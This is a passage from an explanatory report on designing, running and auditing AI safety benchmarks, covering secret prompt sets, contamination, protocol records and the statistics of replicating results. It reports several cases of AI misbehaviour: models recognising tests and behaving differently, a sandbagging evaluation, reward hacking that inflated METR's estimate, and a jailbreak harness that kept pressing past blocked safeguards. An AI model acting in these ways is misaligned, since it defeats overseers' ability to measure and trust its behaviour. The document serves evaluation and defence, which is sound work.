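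MLCommons also restricts what companies may claim. Developers must label results from superseded versions as obsolete, and they may not advertise a grade for a product whose model, system prompt or safeguards differ from those that MLCommons tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if its developer breaks these rules. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between official results in the same version and language, and forbid anyone to publish results from the demo or practice tests. The publication rule stops companies from advertising their results on the easier tests, but it also stops an independent auditor who reruns the practice set and gets a worse result from publishing it.

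### Who holds the secret part

The custodian of the secret prompts has to show them to a model to test it, and most leading models run only on servers that their developers control. MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains that in an official AILuminate test of such a model, a cloud service sends the prompts one at a time and collects the answers. The developer therefore receives all 12,000 secret prompts, which stay secret only if it doesn't keep them or pass them on.

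A contract can forbid the company from logging the prompts for longer than the test requires, letting its staff read them, or training on them. The custodian can also limit how often it runs the test, since every run exposes the prompts again. For its first version, MLCommons withheld the official set and refused to run tests on demand. It did not search the internet for leaked prompts or plant canaries, which are unusual strings that a model could later reproduce only if it had trained on the file. Both precautions take little effort, and anyone building a new prompt set should probably take them.

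To avoid triggering abuse detection, MLCommons makes agreements with developers that authorise the test traffic. But the company then knows which traffic is the test, so a dishonest company could apply a stricter filter to that account than to its customers' accounts. With the company's written permission in advance, the tester could send a random sample of the prompts through ordinary accounts that the company can't identify, and compare the results. Statistical methods may also help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that theirs could detect when a company had changed the model behind its programming interface.

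A developer can't train on test prompts it never receives, so a tester can have the developer submit its model instead of sending the prompts to the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on this principle in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit original datasets that nobody else can access, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment. It then publishes each model's score, with a measure of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

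NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the programme's first three tasks, which apply image analysis to quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them, including the public safety task, tests whether a model behaves safely. The programme started with results from a single model, and NIST plans to accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in the first of the programme's four phases. AITE's design could suit held-back safety prompts, but companies may hesitate to hand over their most valuable models. Testing a bare model in a government facility would also leave out the safeguards in the company's product unless the company supplied those too.

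### Retiring prompts and keeping the trend

A builder should retire a prompt if it leaks, if the rule behind it changes, or if it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones. MLCommons wants to base these decisions on measurements of each prompt instead of a calendar. It has adopted item response theory, a method from school and medical examinations. In a common version, the probability that a model handles a prompt safely is

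P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's overall level of safety, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. Suppose a is 2. For a prompt of difficulty 0, a model at level 0 passes half the time and a model at level 1 passes 88% of the time, so the prompt helps to tell them apart. If b is −4, both pass more than 99.9% of the time and the prompt is almost useless for comparing them.

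The same method can reduce the number of prompts a tester has to reveal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks. Such a short test would reveal very little of the held-back part, but it could not show that a model fails less than once in a thousand prompts, which may be the failure rate that matters for severe harms.

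New prompts may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so some of the old prompts should stay in the set unchanged. These anchor prompts should be a small subset with the same mix of hazards, users, languages and difficulty as the whole set.

Suppose version 1 of a set has 12,000 prompts, and version 2 keeps 3,000 of them as anchors and replaces the other 9,000 (all figures are invented). Last year's model failed on 2.0% of version 1 and 2.0% of the anchors. This year's model fails on 1.0% of the anchors, so the failure rate has halved on the prompts given to both models. Its overall rate still looks worse, at 2.5% of version 2, because it fails on 3.0% of the new prompts.

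The new prompts may be harder, or the anchors may have leaked. To find out which, the tester can run last year's model on the new prompts, if it is still available. If last year's model fails on 6% of them, this year's model has halved the rate on both old and new prompts, and the improvement is probably real. If it fails on 3%, the two models do equally well on the new prompts and the newer model is better only on the old ones, which suggests a leak. Anchors are especially likely to leak because they stay in use longest, so the builder should replace a few in each version.

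MLCommons already has part of what this requires, although it does not call its prompts anchors. It wrote reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and committed to comparing models' results on new and old prompts.

Benchmarks vary widely in how long they stay useful. MLCommons reports that 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 under a framework called BenchRisk, while AILuminate scored 75 and had the best overall score. BenchRisk appears to have developed from a questionnaire that Ghosh and colleagues filled in for AILuminate's paper, so AILuminate's makers knew much of the marking scheme in advance. AILuminate's secret prompts and reserves are still advantages.

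### Detecting contamination

Contamination means test prompts or answers have reached the model, either in training or during the test, for example through web search. It can happen by accident. MLCommons notes that even companies with policies against training on test data struggle to keep it out of their enormous training sets.

The held-back part gives an outsider a way to check. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 public prompts, or 1.0%, and on 30 of 1,000 held-back ones, or 3.0%. If the two parts are equally hard, could chance explain the gap? Together the model failed on 40 of 2,000 prompts, or 2.0%. If that were the true rate for both parts, the standard error of the difference, roughly its typical size by chance, would be

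√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points is about 3.2 times as large, so z ≈ 3.2. A gap at least that big, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 700 tests. The model has very probably had some help with the public prompts, although the figure can't show whether anyone meant to cheat.

This calculation assumes that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Builders sometimes inflate a set by rewording the same idea, which Ghosh and colleagues list as one way benchmarks fail. If each group of 1,000 prompts were 100 ideas in ten wordings, and the model failed on all ten wordings of an idea or none, the comparison would be between one failed idea and three. Then z would be about 1.0, too low to show a real difference. A builder should therefore report the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of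 prompts, and keep all the wordings of an idea on the same side of the split.

Small sets also miss moderate contamination. A gap between 1.0% and 1.5% gives a z of 1.0 with 1,000 prompts in each part, but about 3.5 with 12,000, the size of each part of AILuminate. If the held-back prompts have leaked too, there may be no gap. The best protection is a reserve that the custodian has never sent to any company's servers. If a model does much worse on the reserve than on the other held-back prompts, those other prompts have probably leaked.

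### When the model recognises the test

A model can detect signs that it is being tested even if the prompts are secret. It may then refuse requests that it would otherwise grant, which makes the measured violation rate too low.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives one of the clearest measurements of how often a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it had a reason to. It presented the model with a situation in which high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100%, 100% and 99.6% on three versions of the test. But in 52% of these samples, and 0% of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment.

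The good scores are therefore harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognized the scenario as a test. The gap between 52% and 0% also suggests that something in the scenario revealed the test, and hiding the questions would not have removed that clue.

Astra and Sol each showed signs of awareness less than 10% of the time in the coding tasks OpenAI later used to compare them. Those tasks came from real work, which may be why they aroused less suspicion, but the models and methods also differed. All these figures count only the awareness a model puts in writing, so they are minimums.

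A model that recognises the style of test prompts will recognise it in both the public and the held-back prompts, so comparing results on the two won't reveal the problem. AILuminate's prompts all have this style to some degree, because contractors wrote them to fit a category and each is sent as a single message with no history. A better check is to write some requests twice, once in the usual style of a test and once as part of an ordinary-looking task. If a model fails on 1% of the first kind and 4% of the second, the headline figure makes it look safer than it is. Basing prompts on real conversations can also make a test less obvious. Neither method fully solves the problem, because the tester can't be sure that the model believes the realistic prompts are genuine.

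### Publish the prompts or keep them secret

The argument for publishing a test set is that anyone can then check it for mistakes. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined six public benchmarks for judging whether the scene in an image is safe. In part of one of them, MSSBench, the unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that labeled every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe, whatever its content, was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. The flaw might have lasted for years in a secret benchmark, but because the images and labels were public, Barrios and Barrios could find it and release a corrected selection, on which the rule did no better than chance.

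Keeping the prompts secret also means that readers must trust the auditor instead of the developer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argued for standardised public tests partly because the wider research community could not corroborate private evaluators' results. AILuminate's official grades have a similar weakness. MLCommons does not show developers which official prompts their systems failed, and nobody outside MLCommons can repeat the official test, so a reader who doubts a grade has to take MLCommons' word for it.

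A fully public set may stop measuring anything within a model generation or two. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that DualChem's value depended on using questions that models had never seen. Four of the five tests in Artificial Analysis's index are public, which makes its results easier to examine but more open to contamination. Some prompts are also dangerous to publish. MLCommons withholds the attack strings in its jailbreak benchmark because they could help people misuse AI.

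For most hazards, the stronger argument is for keeping prompts secret temporarily. The builder can publish the rule, the method, the hash and a random sample at the start, and the rest of the prompts when it retires them. Until then, a few outside critics with no stake in the results should be able to read the unpublished prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion of the prompts' quality. Mistakes will be found later than in a public set, but the scores will be more informative in the meantime. The builder should keep attack strings that still work secret even after retiring them.

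## Writing a test protocol that another team can run

Two teams can run the same fixed set of prompts on the same model and get different violation rates, for example because one counts an error message as a safe answer and the other excludes it. The protocol has to settle such choices in writing, ideally before anyone has seen a result, so that another team can repeat the test without consulting the people who designed it.

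In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices affect safety scores. They used a tool for organisations that must choose between models but have no ready-made safety test in their own language. One AI model plays a user, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation. The model under test had the largest effect on the safety score, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the simulated user and 0.25 for the grader. (Partial η² runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation that one factor explains, after removing what the other factors explain.) A team that changed the simulated user or the grader without saying so could easily mistake the effect for a difference between models. Gautam and colleagues conclude that changing any part of the setup creates a new instrument, and that nobody should compare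 its scores directly with the old ones.

### A sample record

The record below describes an invented test of a company's chatbot. The company says the chatbot gives rule-breaking answers to at most 1.2% of a set of dangerous prompts. A token, the unit in which models read and write text, is on average a little shorter than an English word.

| Item | Sample entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
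| Claim | The product breaks the rule on at most 1.2% of prompts | The test may not fit the claim |
| Model version | Example-4, snapshot of 14 October 2026, on the developer's own servers | The second team may test an updated model |
| System prompt | The product's default, full text attached | New instructions can pass for a new model |
| Reasoning and sampling | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 1.0 | Longer reasoning or less randomness may change the rate |
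| Tools | None; web search and memory off | The model may look up the test or remember earlier prompts |
| Harness | Runner 1.3.0, code attached; each prompt opens a new conversation | Retries or added instructions may go unnoticed |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters on, version numbers attached | Readers can't tell whether the figure describes the model or the product |
| Prompts | Set 2.1, all 2,000 held-back prompts, hash attached; no exclusions | The teams may run different prompts |
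| Budget | Up to 4,000 tokens per attempt, reasoning included | A tight limit may cut off an answer before the harmful part |
| Attempts | Three per prompt; the result is the average over all 6,000 | The same answers can produce several different rates |
| Grader | Grader model 2.0, rubric 1.4; it sees the original prompt and the whole answer | A stricter grader can make a model look worse |
| Refusals | No violation; a block by a filter counts as a refusal | Two teams may divide by different totals |
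| Errors | Retry a timeout twice, then list the attempt as missing | The missing attempts may include the hardest prompts |
| Dates | 2–3 November 2026 | Nobody can match the result to later changes in the product |

The entries for attempts and refusals could each determine whether the company's claim holds. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 attempts break the rule, each on a different prompt. The failure rate across all attempts is 60/6,000, or 1.0%. If a prompt fails whenever any of its three attempts does, the rate is 60/2,000, or 3.0%. If it fails only when most of its attempts do, the rate is zero. Now suppose the filter blocked 1,200 of the attempts, and the harness received each block as an error message. A team that discards errors would report 60/4,800, or 1.25%, and conclude that the company had missed its limit.

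A model's name and version do not fully identify what a team tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may accept only shorter inputs, or may quantise the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary with how a provider groups requests for processing.

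The network advises evaluators to catch badly served models by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is sensible for a capability test, but an auditor checking the developer's own figure has to be careful, because someone who looks for bugs only until the two results match will tend to confirm whatever the developer said. The auditor can avoid this by doing all the debugging on public prompts and finalizing the protocol before running the held-back ones.

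The same separation protects against overfitting. Evaluators often adjust instruction wording or settings to get the best performance from a model, and the network calls doing this on the final test prompts one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, although it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Testing an unmodified product with a prompt set requires much less tuning, so a few dozen public prompts may be enough to check that everything works.

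An outside tester with an ordinary account won't be able to fill in every line. The company may not disclose the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the version of the filter, and may change any of them overnight. For each undisclosed setting, the tester should write "product default, not disclosed" and give the date and time. Running the same 50 or so public prompts at the start and end of the test also helps, because a large difference in the results would suggest that the product changed during the test.

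The tester should keep the logs along with the record. The network wants evaluators to keep every input and output, the grader's logs, and the exact version of the code, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. The labels let an auditor ask for all the final runs instead of only the one in the system card. A second team can also apply a different grader to the saved answers without paying to run the model again.

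### How far the setup can move a result

Some of the largest published differences in scores between setups come from capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how safely it behaves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

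OpenAI gives two further examples in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker can practise. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The second is METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR first estimated about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

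The lesson about budgets also applies to tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails to break into a simulated network with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, and a determined attacker may be able to pay for them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising as the budget grows, and that they report the expected cost of a success where testers can make repeated attempts. Even if a model succeeds on only 2% of attempts, at a hypothetical price of $5 an attempt, an attacker would pay only about $250 for each success.

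A violation rate on single prompts depends less on the budget, at least once the model has room to finish its answer, but other parts of the setup can change it just as much. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 11 models on 100 harmful requests, with different attacks, defences and graders. For the six models that they could reach only through an interface, adding one output filter cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. A protocol should therefore name the filters instead of specifying only "filters on", and require testers to report a test on harmless requests alongside the violation rate.

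The choice of what to show the grader had an even larger effect. Hong and colleagues had the same grader judge each saved answer to a disguised harmful request twice. The grader marked between 3% and 18% of the answers as harmful when shown the original, undisguised request, depending on which model had helped to write the disguise. It marked between 83% and 94% of the same answers as harmful when shown the disguised request. A protocol that named only the grader could therefore produce either result.

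Safety testing needs a correction similar to METR's, because a model can pass for the wrong reason. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, one small model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but, on average, to only 24.8% of disguised ones. This drop doesn't show that the model had become more cautious, because in some matched cases models that would answer the plain request failed to understand the disguised one. A protocol should give graders a separate category for answers that show no understanding of the request, because a more capable successor may understand it and comply.

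The harness matters most when the claim is that safeguards will stop an expert. According to OpenAI, specialists at the UK institute found an attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that kept applying the pattern through a long conversation, even after the safeguards had blocked a step. Sending each request once, in its original wording, would probably have made the safeguards look much stronger. OpenAI also points out that testing with an unlimited budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be with a realistic attacker. The protocol should therefore specify the imagined attacker and how much time, money and skill they have.

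### One setup for every model, or the best for each

A team that compares several models can use the same setup for all of them or find the best setup for each. Using the same setup makes it easier to attribute differences in their results to the models themselves, but the setup may suit one model better than the others. Finding the best setup for each model avoids this problem, but the results then depend partly on the team's effort and skill in tuning each one.

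According to OpenAI, the test setup should depend on the claim the test is meant to support. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly put together. To show that one model does better than another, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use a shared harness or a few standard ones chosen in advance. To support a claim about safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. Evaluators may have good reasons to vary the prompts or settings between models, but they should always score the answers with the same criteria and graders.

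A shared harness can still bias the results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long session, so a common harness without that feature would understate what the model can do. The company suggests its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. But OpenAI develops Codex CLI alongside its models, which may give those models an advantage over a competitor's. A team that uses it should at least run a sample of the tasks on a second harness to see whether the ranking changes.

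The right setup for a safety test depends on whether the subject is a model or a product. Someone comparing two chatbots for their users should keep each product's own system prompt and filters, because those are part of what users get, and should use the same prompts, number of attempts, grader and rules for refusals for both. Imposing one system prompt on both would compare the underlying models more fairly, but it would no longer compare the products. An auditor verifying a company's published figure should first copy the company's setup, including its weaknesses, and then test any better setup in a second run with its own record.

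Protocols sometimes have to change, and the team then needs to keep results comparable over time. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again under the new setup. The network recommends version numbers that distinguish major redesigns from small additions and bug fixes. But even a small fix can change a score. Under a stricter reading, closer to that of Gautam and colleagues, the team would rerun at least one older model after any change that could affect the results, regardless of the version number. If nobody can run an older model, the team should start a new trend line.

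### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed American guidance on these questions is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing and running automated benchmark tests of language models, and analysing and reporting the results. It comes from the NIST centre now called CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the first public version on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international network's July guidance still cites that version, so the document apparently remains a draft. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) describes some of the contents, including an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent and advice to record the reasoning effort and temperature.

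The network's document builds on the NIST draft and is written more specifically for third-party evaluators. The two documents agree on a good deal, but they were not developed independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an international consensus. In December 2025 the American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft.

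Neither document was written mainly for safety tests. NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities, and the network explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes automated refusal testing, which is roughly what an auditor does by sending a fixed set of harmful prompts and counting the violations. An auditor can still use most of the advice on settings, logs and versions, but will have to write rules for partial refusals, filter blocks and answers that miss the point, or find them elsewhere.

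OpenAI's playbook covers safeguards and asks for more detail about the harness and budget than many published reports provide. It also calls for evaluators to explain how they looked for reward hacking, contamination, unsolvable tasks, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. However, a footnote says the playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. This is a large omission, because harnesses that let a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves. OpenAI is also one of the companies that outsiders evaluate, so its advice on what counts as a fair test deserves the same scrutiny as its test results.

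The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The network notes that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, internal validity means that the result is sound for the test itself, and external validity means that it also holds under real conditions. A complete protocol record would be good evidence of reproducibility, and a successful rerun by another team would be better evidence, but neither would establish external validity.

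Official guidance is still expanding to cover other kinds of evaluation. NIST opened a second draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system with a given task. Uplift studies also need a protocol for the human participants, because their skills, training and available time can affect the result.

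In July 2026 the British and American institutes released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The assessment gives 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, but these don't measure how much a result would change if another team rebuilt the test from its written description. To measure that, each institute would have to run the test separately, working only from the protocol, and publish its result before seeing the other's.

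## Repeating a safety test and judging whether the results agree

Independent runs of the same test are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of how evaluators report their results, covered 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings. For these, the developers' entries included, on average, 0.0% of the basic details that another team would need to repeat the test, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

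To repeat a test properly, an auditor first agrees with the company on how close the results must be and confirms which model is answering. The auditor then runs the protocol, grades the answers blind and compares the two results. If they differ, the auditor looks for the cause before reporting a verdict.

Suppose a company reports 60 failures in 5,000 prompts (1.2%). An auditor follows the same protocol with 2,000 other prompts, drawn at random from the same pool, and finds 38 failures (1.9%). Has the auditor confirmed the company's result or contradicted it?

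### Fixing the margin first

Before the run, the two parties should agree in writing on how far apart two results can be and still count as agreeing. Someone who sees 1.2% and 1.9% before setting that margin can justify either answer. The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the figure. If company policy forbids release at 2% or more, a result of 1.2% would stay under the limit even if it were off by half a percentage point, so a margin of 0.5 points is reasonable.

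A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test and treat a non-significant result as agreement. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so an auditor who ran 50 prompts and saw no failures would "confirm" a claimed failure rate of either 1% or 5%.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. It then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In a standard version called two one-sided tests, run at the usual 5% level, the results agree only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of machine translation, uses this version with a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that.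 It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

### Checking which model is answering

The model behind a company's interface may no longer be the one the company tested. Providers usually let customers request a fixed version of a model. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, or alter the model itself to block a new jailbreak.

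A dishonest provider could also swap models on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that serve a compressed model, answer a random share of requests with a cheaper one, or detect benchmark questions and treat them differently. A swap could produce the whole gap in the example. If one in ten of the auditor's requests went to a cheaper model that fails on 8% of prompts, the overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 1.9%. A company could instead send the auditor's requests to a safer model than its customers get.

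Detecting a substituted model is easiest when the auditor has a copy of the claimed model, either downloaded publicly or lent by the company. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the model behind the interface behaves identically to the copy, and tries to disprove this with as few paid requests as possible. The requests should look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't treat them differently.

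But honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature, add a system prompt or discourage repetition, and a simple comparison may mistake any of these for a swap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate such choices. It gives each answer a score,

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where the sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, s is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it), H is the average surprisal that the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. An answer that the claimed model would be unlikely to write gets a high z.

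A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the scores average about zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this correction. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set by running the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 services that made no substitution. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, for less than 16 cents in fees per audit. But the test never caught a 10% swap, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. Auditors need to detect this kind of swap when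 they check a claim about a model's version.

Outsiders don't have copies of the leading closed models, so they can usually check only whether a model has changed since an earlier date. One way is to record the probabilities that some interfaces return with each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that these reveal changes as small as a single step of further training. If the interface returns only text, the auditor can use the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A slight change in the model can change which token it favors. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

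The auditor should take such a fingerprint before and after the run. The company must also have taken one when it ran its own test, so that the auditor can detect changes made in the weeks between that test and the audit. If the fingerprints differ, something has changed, though the change may have no effect on safety. The model is probably the same if they match, but the auditor still has to trust the company about which model was fingerprinted.

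### Comparing the two rates

Even if the fingerprints match, the auditor's result will differ somewhat from the company's, because a model's outputs are partly random and one sample of prompts may be slightly harder than another. If the true failure rate were exactly 1.2%, the auditor would expect 24 failures in 2,000 prompts, and about 95% of runs would produce between 15 and 33.

The auditor's 38 lies outside that range, but the company's 1.2% also comes from a sample. The standard test allows for chance in both results. Together the teams found 98 failures in 7,000 prompts, or 1.4%. If that were the true rate for both, the standard error of the difference would be

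√(0.014 × 0.986 × (1/5,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0031

and z would be 0.007 / 0.0031, or about 2.25. (This z measures the gap between the two rates and has nothing to do with the one used to detect swapped models.) A gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 40 comparisons, so by the usual 5% standard the results differ.

However, as in the test for contamination, related prompts weaken the result. If they come in groups of m wordings, the variance grows by a factor of

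1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, normally between 0 and 1. With groups of five and a ρ of 0.25, the variance doubles. The standard error rises to 0.0044, z falls to about 1.6, and a gap this large would arise by chance about once in nine comparisons. The same 38 failures no longer count as a significant difference.

An auditor with the full results can estimate ρ instead of guessing it. A NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate separately how much results vary between prompts and between attempts at the same prompt. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier models and found that in many cases they estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

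With the doubled variance, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. It includes zero, so the auditor hasn't shown that the results differ, but it also extends far beyond the margin of 0.5, so the auditor hasn't shown that they agree. The test was too small to tell which is true. The auditor can add that the data are evidence against a gap larger than 1.5 points, as long as nobody later presents 1.5 as the agreed margin.

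If the auditor had rerun the company's own prompts, the teams could have compared results prompt by prompt. This method removes the variation from using different prompts and usually makes the comparison more precise. But the company has to share its result for each prompt, and the auditor can't tell from it whether the company chose an easy sample.

### Correcting for grader error

Some of the remaining difference may come from the graders. The auditor should have people label a sample of answers without telling them which team's run produced each answer or how the automatic grader marked it. Otherwise, someone who distrusts the company may lean towards finding failures.

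Suppose the company keeps its grader private, so the auditor builds another from the same written rule. Human labels show that both graders catch 90% of real failures. But the company's grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, and the auditor's wrongly flags 0.8%. The observed rate combines failures that the grader catches with harmless answers that it flags by mistake:

observed = true × true-positive rate + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

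Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for AI graders. For the two teams it gives

- company: (1.2% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 1.2%
- auditor: (1.9% − 0.8%) / (90% − 0.8%) ≈ 1.2%

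The gap has disappeared. About 16 of the auditor's 38 flags were false alarms, against about 5 of the company's 60. Because almost 99% of the answers are harmless, even a small error rate on them produces many of the flags. The 0.7-point difference in the false-positive rate would hardly matter if half the answers were harmful.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels. If the auditor's 0.8% came from 8 mistakes in 1,000 harmless answers, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.57%, which would put the corrected failure rate between 0.4% and 1.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. When failures are rare, it may be simpler for people to read every flagged answer, 98 in this case, and remove the false alarms. Missed failures are much harder to find, since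 there are probably only two or three among the auditor's 1,962 unflagged answers.

Even if the error rates were known exactly, the 90% interval for the corrected difference would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 points. The correction removes the main reason to think the results differ, but it doesn't show that they agree to within 0.5 points. To show that, the auditor would need nearly 9,000 prompts and a grader as good as the company's, even if the two estimates were identical.

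The formula can also make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors grow as the denominator shrinks. The denominator is about 0.9 in the example, but for one AI grader marking biology questions it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying error rates measured on one model to another could even give a confident result in favour of the worse model. An auditor should therefore measure the grader's errors on answers from the model under test. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a grader reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

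### Why graders differ

Two teams using the same grader model can still get different results if they word its instructions differently. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The grader used them to mark six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the grader's assigned role moved that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

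The effect varied by model and by type of harm. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and wording mattered far more for copyright (39.6 points) than for chemical and biological harm (4.3). Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which version was most accurate. A gap of 0.7 points between a company and an auditor is small compared with these swings.

A grader may also fail to apply the rule it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI graders unusual safety policies, but the graders mostly kept applying the boundary they had learned in training. An auditor who adds an unusual company rule to a grader's instructions may therefore not be measuring compliance with that rule, and should test the grader on cases where the rule and common opinion conflict.

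A model's ranking can also depend on how the scorer treats ambiguous answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared small models on several safety tests and found that this choice changed the ranking substantially on three of them, including HarmBench. The ranking stayed fairly stable on a fourth test, which had fewer ambiguous answers.

The grader may also change between the two runs if its developer replaces it with a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. One new version was more lenient, and another was stricter on specially constructed examples but not clearly so on ordinary ones. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although the defects it listed still helped separate sound proposals from flawed ones.

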